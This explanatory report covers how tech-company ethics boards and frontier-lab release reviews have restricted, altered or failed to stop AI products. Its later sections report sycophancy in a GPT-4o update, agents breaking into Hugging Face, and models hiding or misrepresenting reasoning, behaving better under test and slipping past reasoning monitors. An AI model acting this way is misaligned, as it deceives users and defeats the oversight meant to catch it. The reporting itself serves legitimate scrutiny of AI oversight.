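Ethics reviewers at Google, Microsoft and IBM have turned away paying customers and put limits on products. Executives can overrule a technology company's reviewers, much as the chief constable of West Midlands Police can reject the advice of the force's ethics committee. Nobody outside the companies knows how often reviews stop or change products, because the companies publish how many reviews they hold but not how many have that effect. Some refusals were temporary, and Google and Meta have since changed their reviews.

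### How Google Cloud reviews a product or a deal

In June 2018 Google published AI principles that listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that the company would not build, including weapons and surveillance tools that violate international norms. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other organisations, applied the principles through two committees called Iced Tea and Lemonaid.

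*At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'* (Kahn, 2022) describes two ethics reviews. Iced Tea examined general products that many customers could use, and began when Google Cloud planned a new product based on advanced technology. A proposed deal to build custom AI for a single customer went to Lemonaid. *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020) reports that Google Cloud reviewed deals well before anyone signed a contract. That made refusing easier, because the company had not yet promised the customer anything.

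The review committees included junior staff and senior executives, some with a background in philosophy or social science. They could approve a project, narrow it, attach guidance or contract terms, or reject it. They narrowed the face recognition product, so Google Cloud built a tool that recognises celebrities instead of one that could identify anybody.

The committees did not always make the final decision. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, reviewers decide ordinary cases, but a council of senior executives decides those that might affect several products. Earlier decisions serve as precedents. Frey, who helped run the process, argues against an ethics checklist because whether a project is acceptable depends on how the technology, data and setting combine.

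### How Microsoft reviews sensitive uses

Microsoft calls its review of higher-risk AI the Sensitive Uses programme. Staff must report a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, such as access to health care
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights

The city's face-matching cameras would meet the third test, and probably the first. Under Microsoft's internal rules, teams must also check their systems against these definitions at least once a year, because a product can gain new uses after launch.

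The programme began in Aether, an ethics advisory committee that the researcher Eric Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded in 2016. It moved to a new Office of Responsible AI in 2019, according to *Aether Committee*, on Horvitz's website. The reviewers now include engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and they can consult a panel of colleagues with expertise in areas such as human rights and privacy.

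Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows one request through the earlier version of the process. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at a prison, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. An employee reported the request, and a colleague trained in the company's AI policies gathered the facts and looked for precedents. The case then went to a working group of experts. A more difficult case could have gone on to the full Aether committee and finally to Microsoft's senior leaders, who decide novel cases with large consequences.

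The working group refused to support using the technology for traffic stops, because it thought the technology was too immature for a setting where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. It approved a trial version for the prison, on condition that people stayed in control, staff received training and the agency came back before using the system for anything else. Microsoft says the customer decided not to pursue the traffic stops after hearing the objections.

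Biometric Update describes what seems to be the same refusal, in which Microsoft turned down a Californian police department that wanted live face recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras. The decision held for that customer, and Microsoft later widened it. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the company said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it.

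### The vetoes that Reuters documented

In September 2021 Reuters published an account of several decisions that the companies had not previously disclosed. Claims Journal carries the full report.

In the clearest case, Google Cloud refused to build AI that would help a financial company decide whom to lend money to. The company made the request in September 2020. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share of it, but its ethics committee, Lemonaid, which had about 20 members, voted unanimously against the project in October. The committee reasoned that a system trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other groups. It had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, and it now ruled out every deal related to creditworthiness until researchers found better ways to deal with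 bias.

Google also restricted software that reads emotions from faces. In 2020 its senior executive council held back new services that did this, partly because people from different cultures associate the same facial expressions with different feelings. Iced Tea then re-examined a 2015 product that classified photographs as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. It blocked 13 emotions that Google had planned to add, such as embarrassment and contentment, and considered replacing the product with one that would describe a frown or a smile without interpreting it.

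Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. A board of about 20 IBM department leaders considered the request and declined it, because staff could do the checks by hand without anyone keeping photographs for an AI database.

Microsoft's review delayed a product and attached conditions to its use, but did not stop it. The product was software that can imitate a person's voice from a short sample. Reviewers debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith before they allowed a full release in February 2021. Customers had to show that the speaker had consented, and a team that included staff trained in Microsoft's AI policies had to approve each purchase.

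These are good examples of substantive change, and the lending case is the most persuasive because Google gave up money it expected to earn. But an AI system that makes lending decisions for a bank could also break American anti-discrimination laws, so Google's lawyers might have objected if the ethics committee had not. The committee also does not seem to have been in conflict with the sales department. Its counterpart in sales had been eager for a general ruling, perhaps because its members were tired of preparing bids that Lemonaid would reject.

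All the accounts come from the companies' own ethics chiefs. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who described the lending vote to Reuters, sat on both Google Cloud committees and wrote the company's 2020 description of them. The heads of AI ethics at Microsoft and IBM described their own panels' decisions. They had good access to the facts, but they had an interest in showing that the reviews worked and could choose which cases to mention. The Reuters report does not quote a rejected client or an engineer who was overruled. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent company committees would be excellent but unrealistic to expect.

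### What became of the decisions

Google refused to score borrowers, but it still built AI for lenders. In October 2020, the month of the vote, Google Cloud announced Lending DocAI, which extracts information from mortgage applicants' documents. The ban was narrow enough to allow this task, which is much less contentious than judging who deserves a loan. Lemonaid had told the sales team that Google hoped to develop credit applications someday, and it is unclear whether the ban still applies.

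Google's documentation for its Vision service still listed detection of joy, sorrow, anger and surprise in 2025, four years after the Iced Tea committee had considered dropping it. The committee was more successful at blocking new features than at withdrawing one that customers already used. Microsoft, by contrast, announced in June 2022 that it would remove tools for inferring emotion, gender and age from its face analysis service, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them.

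Kahn's article gives another example of a changed position. In early 2022 Andrew Moore, then head of AI at Google Cloud, said the company had been wary of software that detects whether factory workers are wearing safety equipment, because managers could use it to monitor staff or obstruct a union. Google later included a detector for protective equipment in Vertex AI Vision, its service for analysing video. Reviewers may have found safeguards that satisfied them, or the company may have accepted the risk.

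IBM announced the end of its face-recognition service six months after its board turned down the fever-detection request. In 2023, however, *The Verge* and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract of about $70 million with the UK Home Office for a biometric system that includes face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because it had given up only "general-purpose" face recognition and the British system was not for mass surveillance.

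Microsoft kept its controls on voice imitation while it extended the product. A later version, Personal Voice, can copy a speaker from a much shorter recording, but customers still have to apply for access and provide a recorded statement of consent. Of the four decisions, this one has probably lasted best, because it is easier for a company to keep conditions on a product that earns money than to keep refusing to sell one.

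### What the case counts leave out

Microsoft publishes more figures about its reviews than most companies. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records over 1,900 submissions to the Sensitive Uses programme since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of these recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence, and nearly 30% were custom projects for customers. Microsoft also held nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the same twelve months.

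In its account of the programme, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that 77% of the cases in 2024 involved generative AI and that health and life sciences produced more submissions than any other field, but it does not give the number of cases.

Neither report's account of the programme gives the number of projects the reviewers refused, delayed or changed. The published figures are consistent with the reviewers having refused 1% of the 1,900 submissions (19 projects) or 10% (190 projects). Even a count of these outcomes would omit any projects that teams never submitted because they expected the reviewers to object.

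The reports do describe individual cases, and these four went through Sensitive Uses review.

| Product | Safeguard that Microsoft describes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Voice, a talking assistant (2024) | A filter blocks speech that strays too far from the approved voices | The technology |
| Smart Impression, which drafts summaries of radiology reports | The feature is off by default, and a radiologist must sign off each draft | The technology and its use |
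| Copilot Cowork, an office agent (2026) | The agent asks before it sends or alters anything, unless the user has already agreed | The technology |
| Copilot Health, for personal health questions (2026) | The assistant asks about missing details, and the first users were selected US adults | The technology and who can use it |

Microsoft released all four. The safeguards are built into the products, but the reports don't describe the original designs, so readers can't tell which safeguards the review added. The link to the review is clearest for Smart Impression, because Microsoft says the team chose its safeguards to meet the reviewers' requirements. But hospitals would be very unlikely to buy software that files unsigned radiology reports, so Microsoft would probably have required signatures even without the review.

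Customer complaints sometimes lead to product changes that a company's own reviews did not. Microsoft 365 Copilot went through privacy, security and AI reviews before each release, but administrators still couldn't switch off its web searches without also switching off other features. After administrators complained, Microsoft added a separate control for web search in November 2024.

Google's figures have similar gaps. Google reported in December 2018 that it had completed more than 100 reviews in six months. Most of the projects complied with its principles, but it modified some and held back a small number. Business Insider found that the reviews did not include Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China and one of the company's most controversial projects at the time.

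Four years later, Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) mentioned "hundreds" of reviews and said that most projects won approval if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. For datasets and models, the "consistent outcome" was a published document describing them. Such documents can help other developers avoid misusing a model, but they don't change the model. The number of reviews also isn't the number of projects, since LaMDA, an early conversational system, had gone through eleven reviews.

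The same update does describe in detail how one restriction was gradually lifted. Google's reviewers worried about fake photographs of real people, so in early internal tests the company's image generators could not depict people at all. Employees complained that competing tools had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing detector could pick out the realistic ones, which let Google permit drawings and other unrealistic pictures of people. It still withheld Imagen, one of the generators, from the public because of bias and other risks.

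A year later, Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported that the company had agreed to make image generation available, including realistic pictures of people, with tests and filters. The review had delayed the feature and led to some technical work, but competitors' products had weakened the case for continuing to withhold it. This example does not show whether similar reviews hold back the most capable AI models.

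### What Microsoft learned from a newspaper

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The unit had collected the calls through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had said in May, after employee protests and an earlier inquiry, that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

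Microsoft opened a second inquiry after the article appeared. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself, partly because it had promised not to look at customers' data.

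This was a bigger intervention than any in Microsoft's published case studies because it took services away from a major government customer that was already using them. It also shows a weakness in pre-launch review. A Sensitive Uses panel can examine a face-recognition system that a police force asks Microsoft to build, but ordinary storage looks much the same whether it holds payroll records or intercepted calls. Distinguishing between these uses requires information about what the customer is doing with the storage. In this case, journalists had that information, and employees and the public were already pressing the company to act.

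Microsoft's withdrawal had a clearer effect on the company's role than on the surveillance. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and planned to use another provider.

### Axon's ethics board

In 2018 Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outsiders to review its plans. The members included academics, civil liberties advocates and people with police experience. The board could publish its advice, but Axon did not have to follow it.

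In June 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because it found the technology too unreliable to justify its use and was concerned that it performed worse for some groups than others. Axon agreed not to sell face matching for its cameras at that time, but continued its research. Poor accuracy would also have been a commercial problem, so the board may have persuaded Axon, or it may have given the company a respectable reason for a decision it was already inclined to make.

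The second major test, a harder one, was Axon's proposal for a limited police pilot of a drone that carried a Taser. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against it. On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, and proposed placing them in schools and other buildings alongside networks of surveillance cameras. This plan was much broader than the one the board had rejected, and the board had not had a chance to review it properly.

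Board members had pleaded with Axon not to make the announcement. Within days of it, nine of them, a majority of the board, resigned, and Smith paused the project. The formal vote had failed to restrain the company, but the pause came amid both the resignations and wide public criticism, and their effects cannot be separated. Unlike Google's internal reviewers, the board members could resign publicly without losing their jobs.

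Axon later set up a different advisory body, and its earlier decision on face recognition did not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could check faces against a watchlist of about 7,000 people. The Associated Press reported that up to 50 officers would take part and would not receive live alerts, because staff would examine the results afterwards. Smith described the trial as early research, not a product launch.

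Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the original board, told the Associated Press he was concerned that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny. Axon argued that the technology had improved since 2019. If it has improved enough, going ahead is consistent with the board's advice, which rested heavily on reliability. But Axon made that judgement without the board that had set the condition. Edmonton's police sent their privacy impact assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner on the day they announced the trial, which left little time for it to affect the design.

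### What developers wanted from a checklist

Most product decisions never reach an ethics board, so many companies have tried to give development teams a tool of their own. The best-known study of what those teams want, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the spread of generative AI. Madaio, Stark and colleagues interviewed practitioners and held workshops to revise a draft fairness checklist. In all, 48 people from 12 technology companies took part.

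Many of them described fairness work as improvised. It depended on individuals who cared about the subject and raised it without formal authority, which sometimes harmed their careers. These individuals hoped an official checklist would give them a legitimate reason to ask for time and question a launch. The interviewee who used the Data Ethics Canvas to justify awkward questions made the same point several years later.

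The practitioners also saw that a team under pressure might tick a checklist's boxes without thinking, or treat fairness as a technical problem with a single correct answer. They wanted items that would start a discussion and fit their existing stages of work. The resulting checklist covers a system from the first idea to maintenance after launch, and includes a prompt to consider abandoning the system if the team cannot reduce its potential harms.

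Madaio and colleagues studied what people wanted from a checklist. They did not test whether using one changed products. Participants believed a checklist's success would depend on support from managers and on rewards for doing the work. Those conditions apply to other kinds of review too.

### From human reviewers to automated forms

Companies have since tried to make reviews faster by automating parts of them. At Microsoft, employees now answer a small set of factual questions, and software assigns the product a risk level and a matching list of requirements. The company says it added quality checks at the same time. Automation could free reviewers to focus on difficult cases, if the questions identify them.

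Meta has gone further. Citing internal documents, the American public broadcaster NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, a team at Facebook or Instagram generally could not launch a new feature until human reviewers had considered how it might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. Under the new procedure, the team fills in a questionnaire, usually receives an instant decision with a list of requirements, and then confirms for itself that it has met them.

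Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using people for new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. One former executive warned that more products would launch faster and with less scrutiny. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation and said automation had reduced the need for them.

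If human reviewers had approved nearly all low-risk features unchanged, replacing them with automatic approval would alter very few products. The danger is in features that look routine on the questionnaire, such as a new messaging option for teenagers, because a human reviewer can ask questions that nobody thought of when writing it. Meta could compare the two methods by sending a random sample of automatically approved features to human reviewers and counting how many they would have changed.

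### Google's new principles

Google has changed both where its reviewers sit in the company and the rules they apply. In 2022 it moved the central review team into its compliance office. In 2023 the team held more than 500 reviews, over twice as many as in 2022, and Google began to merge the work into its general system for managing business risks. In January 2024 *Wired* reported that Google had split up the team and that its founder, Jen Gennai, had left the role. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is also moving a 90-person AI responsibility team from its DeepMind research division to global affairs. Critics fear that the team will lose independence and access to the people building the technology.

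Google presents this kind of integration as progress. Its responsible AI work is now "fully embedded" in research and product development, according to company leaders quoted in AI Magazine (2026), and combines human judgement with automated checks. Reviewers who work alongside engineers can raise problems earlier, but they may also find it harder to oppose a launch that their own managers want.

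In February 2025, Google removed its list of applications that it would not pursue. Fortune (2025) reports that Google dropped its promises not to build weapons designed to hurt people or surveillance that violates international norms. The new principles instead promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google (2025) still describes a process of launch requirements, help with reducing risks, and reviews by senior leaders.

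Before 2025, a Google reviewer who objected to a weapons project could point to an explicit ban, and a manager who disagreed had to explain why the ban did not apply. Google's surveillance promise also led to a three-step review framework, which the company was testing in 2022. Reviewers examined a surveillance tool's purpose, the kind of customer, and the possible safeguards. Under the new wording, reviewers can still recommend against such a project, but they have to argue that its harms outweigh its benefits.

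The old list did not ban military work and left room for interpretation, so the revision does not by itself explain Google's later contracts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over the company's military contracts. Google says it oversees its public-sector work, but outsiders cannot tell whether any reviewer objected to the classified-network agreement or asked for conditions.

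## Do release reviews at AI labs hold back models?

Release reviews at AI labs are narrower than Google's project reviews, which now weigh harms against benefits case by case. Lab staff test a new model for particular dangerous abilities and compare the results with thresholds written in advance. Since 2025, these reviews have led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards to several models, but it is less clear whether they have kept any model from the public. Anthropic withheld its strongest model from general release in April 2026, but said its written policy had not required this. Both companies have also loosened parts of their rules.

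### From test results to a decision

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests its models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, it rates an ability High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with a High ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a Critical ability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

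A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, examines the evidence and recommends safeguards. As The Decoder points out, the company's leaders make the final decision, though a committee of the board can overrule them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar procedure called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

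Nobody can safely check whether a model would help an amateur build a biological weapon, so testers give it easier tasks, such as solving problems that come up in a laboratory. A model that fails these tasks is probably not dangerous in that way. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but testers can no longer rule it out, so the company may treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

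An ethical matrix can include any concern, but it doesn't determine the decision. A release review covers only a short list of dangers, but if it finds one, the company has already chosen the consequence, before knowing which product would be affected. That should make the finding harder to dismiss on launch day. However, a danger missing from the list may get little attention, and the company can rewrite the list.

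### Stricter safeguards for two products in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. The threshold for these protections was that a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out. In one trial where people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, those using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet.

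The company therefore added classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers about such weapons. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

There is good evidence that the written procedure caused these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. On the same day as Opus 4, Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose users had scored 42% in the trial. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter standard and released it under the old one. A general change of attitude at Anthropic would not explain why it treated the two models differently.

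But the company had made the standard easier to meet eight days earlier. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required its security to stop some insiders from stealing model weights, such as skilled employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

The classifiers also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. A safeguard changes what a model can do only in the conversations it covers. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in a risk report that its policy requires, so the procedure that had failed to keep the filters on did eventually reveal the failure.

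OpenAI made a similar decision when it launched ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and run code, on 17 July 2025. The company's threshold for a High ability was that a model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent met this threshold, but treated it as High as a precaution. One program flagged conversations about biology, and a second, more capable one judged whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI could also suspend users who seemed to be seeking weapons.

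The framework probably contributed to these safeguards, because OpenAI had started preparing for this threshold before the launch. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites the preparations the company announced in June 2025 as a case in which the framework guided its work. However, this case has no close comparison like Sonnet 4, and OpenAI had other reasons to fear selling a product that could help someone make a weapon. Neither review stopped a release, but both led to substantive changes in how the product worked.

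### The GPT-4o update that passed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and could encourage users' anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained.

According to OpenAI's account, the update had done well in automated tests and the small group of users who tried it had liked it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so managers had to weigh these favourable results against the testers' vague misgiving. They released the update, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down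 ratings, since people often give high ratings to answers that please them.

Open discussion is good at exploring concerns like the testers' unease. But the testers in this review had no threshold to cite, so no rule required anyone to wait. OpenAI's framework for severe harms would not have helped either, because it did not list flattery as a danger. Ten days earlier, the company had shortened that list. It stopped testing models for persuasion before release and, as Fortune (2025) reports, said it would deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Persuasion and flattery are different problems, though, and a test for one could easily have missed the other.

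OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said that poor reliability, deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even without a precise measurement, and that it would give more weight to testers who try the model by hand. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for users. The effect of these changes depends on whether managers will delay a popular product because of a tester's impression, and OpenAI has not published how many launches have been blocked this way.

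### Models restricted or withheld in 2026

The companies' decisions in 2026 went further than adding filters.

| Model | What the company did | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity | Allowed with conditions |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Released one model in two forms, with risky abilities blocked in the public one | Redesigned for the public |
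| Anthropic's Model 2 | Kept it for internal use, with no plans to release it | Withheld, for unclear reasons |
| OpenAI's Astra (August) | Paused internal work that did not meet new security rules | Partly delayed |

Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a lab holding back a model. Anthropic said in the system card, the technical document it publishes with a model, that it had decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities. But it also said the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

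Anthropic's tests probably influenced the decision, since the company could hardly have known how capable the model was without them, but its written rules did not require it to withhold the model from general release. A defender can say that Anthropic was more cautious than it had promised to be. A sceptic can reply that a policy meant to prevent catastrophes would have allowed the general release of a model that Anthropic itself considered too risky to release that way.

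Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed the Mythos delay among the safety measures that had cost the company the most. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that these measures were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of them. He does not say whether the Mythos delay was one of those.

When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, its policy does require it to publish an explanation of how the new model affects the report's analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline for this explanation. If so, Anthropic was late with a document it had promised, even though it restricted the model voluntarily.

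Anthropic only partly restricted its next model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. The safeguards are a substantive change for nearly everyone who uses the model, and they let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities while withholding a few.

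Model 2 is harder to interpret. Anthropic disclosed it in August and said it had no plans to release it, although it was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz considers several possible reasons in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Labs build many models they never intend to sell, so a review did not necessarily stop a model that went unreleased.

The link between a threshold and a pause is clearest for Astra. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical ability in cybersecurity, and announced this the next day. A model meets that threshold if it can do either of two things without much human help:

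- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal

OpenAI then paused any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It isolated the model's test environments, limited its access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can interrupt dangerous actions. It also promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on further tests.

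The timing strongly suggests that the framework affected what OpenAI did that week. But the company would probably have tightened its internal security anyway, because the month before, OpenAI agents other than Astra had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not say how much work it paused or for how long. The finding delayed or altered some of the work but did not keep the Astra line off the market, since by December a version called GPT-6.2 Astra was among the strongest models available to the public.

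### How the companies changed their thresholds

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The original version limited the risk that remained after safeguards to "medium", so a model with dangerous abilities could already pass if its safeguards were good enough. The revision was therefore a smaller change than it sounds in Fortune, which reports that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a high-risk one if it had taken appropriate precautions.

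A new clause about competitors loosened the rules more clearly. If another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is still a serious weakness, because the least careful lab could lead a more careful one to lower its standards.

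*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis from the time, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it specifies little about the level of assurance OpenAI needs. The analysis also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical ability. Sixteen months later, when Astra approached that threshold, the company was still putting new controls in place.

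Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Under its earlier policy, it had promised to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead has separate sections for what the whole industry should do, Anthropic's own safety plans, and regular risk reports with external review. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticises version 3 for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

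Anthropic has continued to revise its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. In August, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for two dangers: automated AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons.

Sceptics argue that a threshold constrains a company only if it sometimes forces a decision the company would rather avoid. If the company can move the threshold whenever a model gets close, its decisions will always comply with the rule, and outsiders cannot tell whether the rule had any effect. The best example is Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before the Opus 4 launch, when the company was about to have to meet that standard.

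The labs also have a reasonable case for revision. They wrote their first thresholds in 2023 for abilities that no model had, and some turned out to be vague or hard to test. Anthropic (2026) presents version 3 as a way to keep what had worked, fix the shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent. Amodei has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead.

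Kaplan's argument is strongest if a pause would hand the lead to a less careful company. It also means that the old promise was weakest in the situation it was written for, when stopping would be expensive. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the British research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. GovAI values the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

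Some revisions have made the rules stricter, such as OpenAI's new launch checks after the GPT-4o update and Anthropic's external reviews. Even a threshold that a company can change constrains it somewhat, because the company has to loosen a published rule in public and explain why. The threshold could constrain the company more if any looser version applied only to models it had not yet started training. A team could then no longer get the standard lowered for a model that had just failed to meet it.

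### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports and has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion while finding the evidence for it weak.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. Most of the tests had become too easy for its models, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because later evidence, including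 its own tests, suggested that the model could not automate research.

Anthropic's August report covered models that existed by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

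If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it may rise with each stronger model even if Anthropic follows the same review procedure. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

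METR had much more access for its next review, in November. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two informed groups could therefore disagree about whether the same models had reached a written threshold, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

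Outsiders cannot easily check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate worry, since details of how a lab automates its research would be useful to rivals.

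These reviews also came too late to affect the decisions they examined. Jurkovic and colleagues published theirs on 20 October, more than three months after the date the risk report covered. METR's criticism may well improve the next report, and Anthropic has since announced better access for outside evaluators. But METR cannot block a model's release the way a research ethics board can block a study.

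### What lab employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, describes the labs' internal debates, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Many employees at both companies no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

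Release reviews are less reliable when a model hides its reasoning. OpenAI's monitors for Astra read the model's written reasoning, so they will miss a plan that the model does not write down. A model that recognises a test can also behave better in it than it would with customers, in which case a result below the threshold would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. But several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

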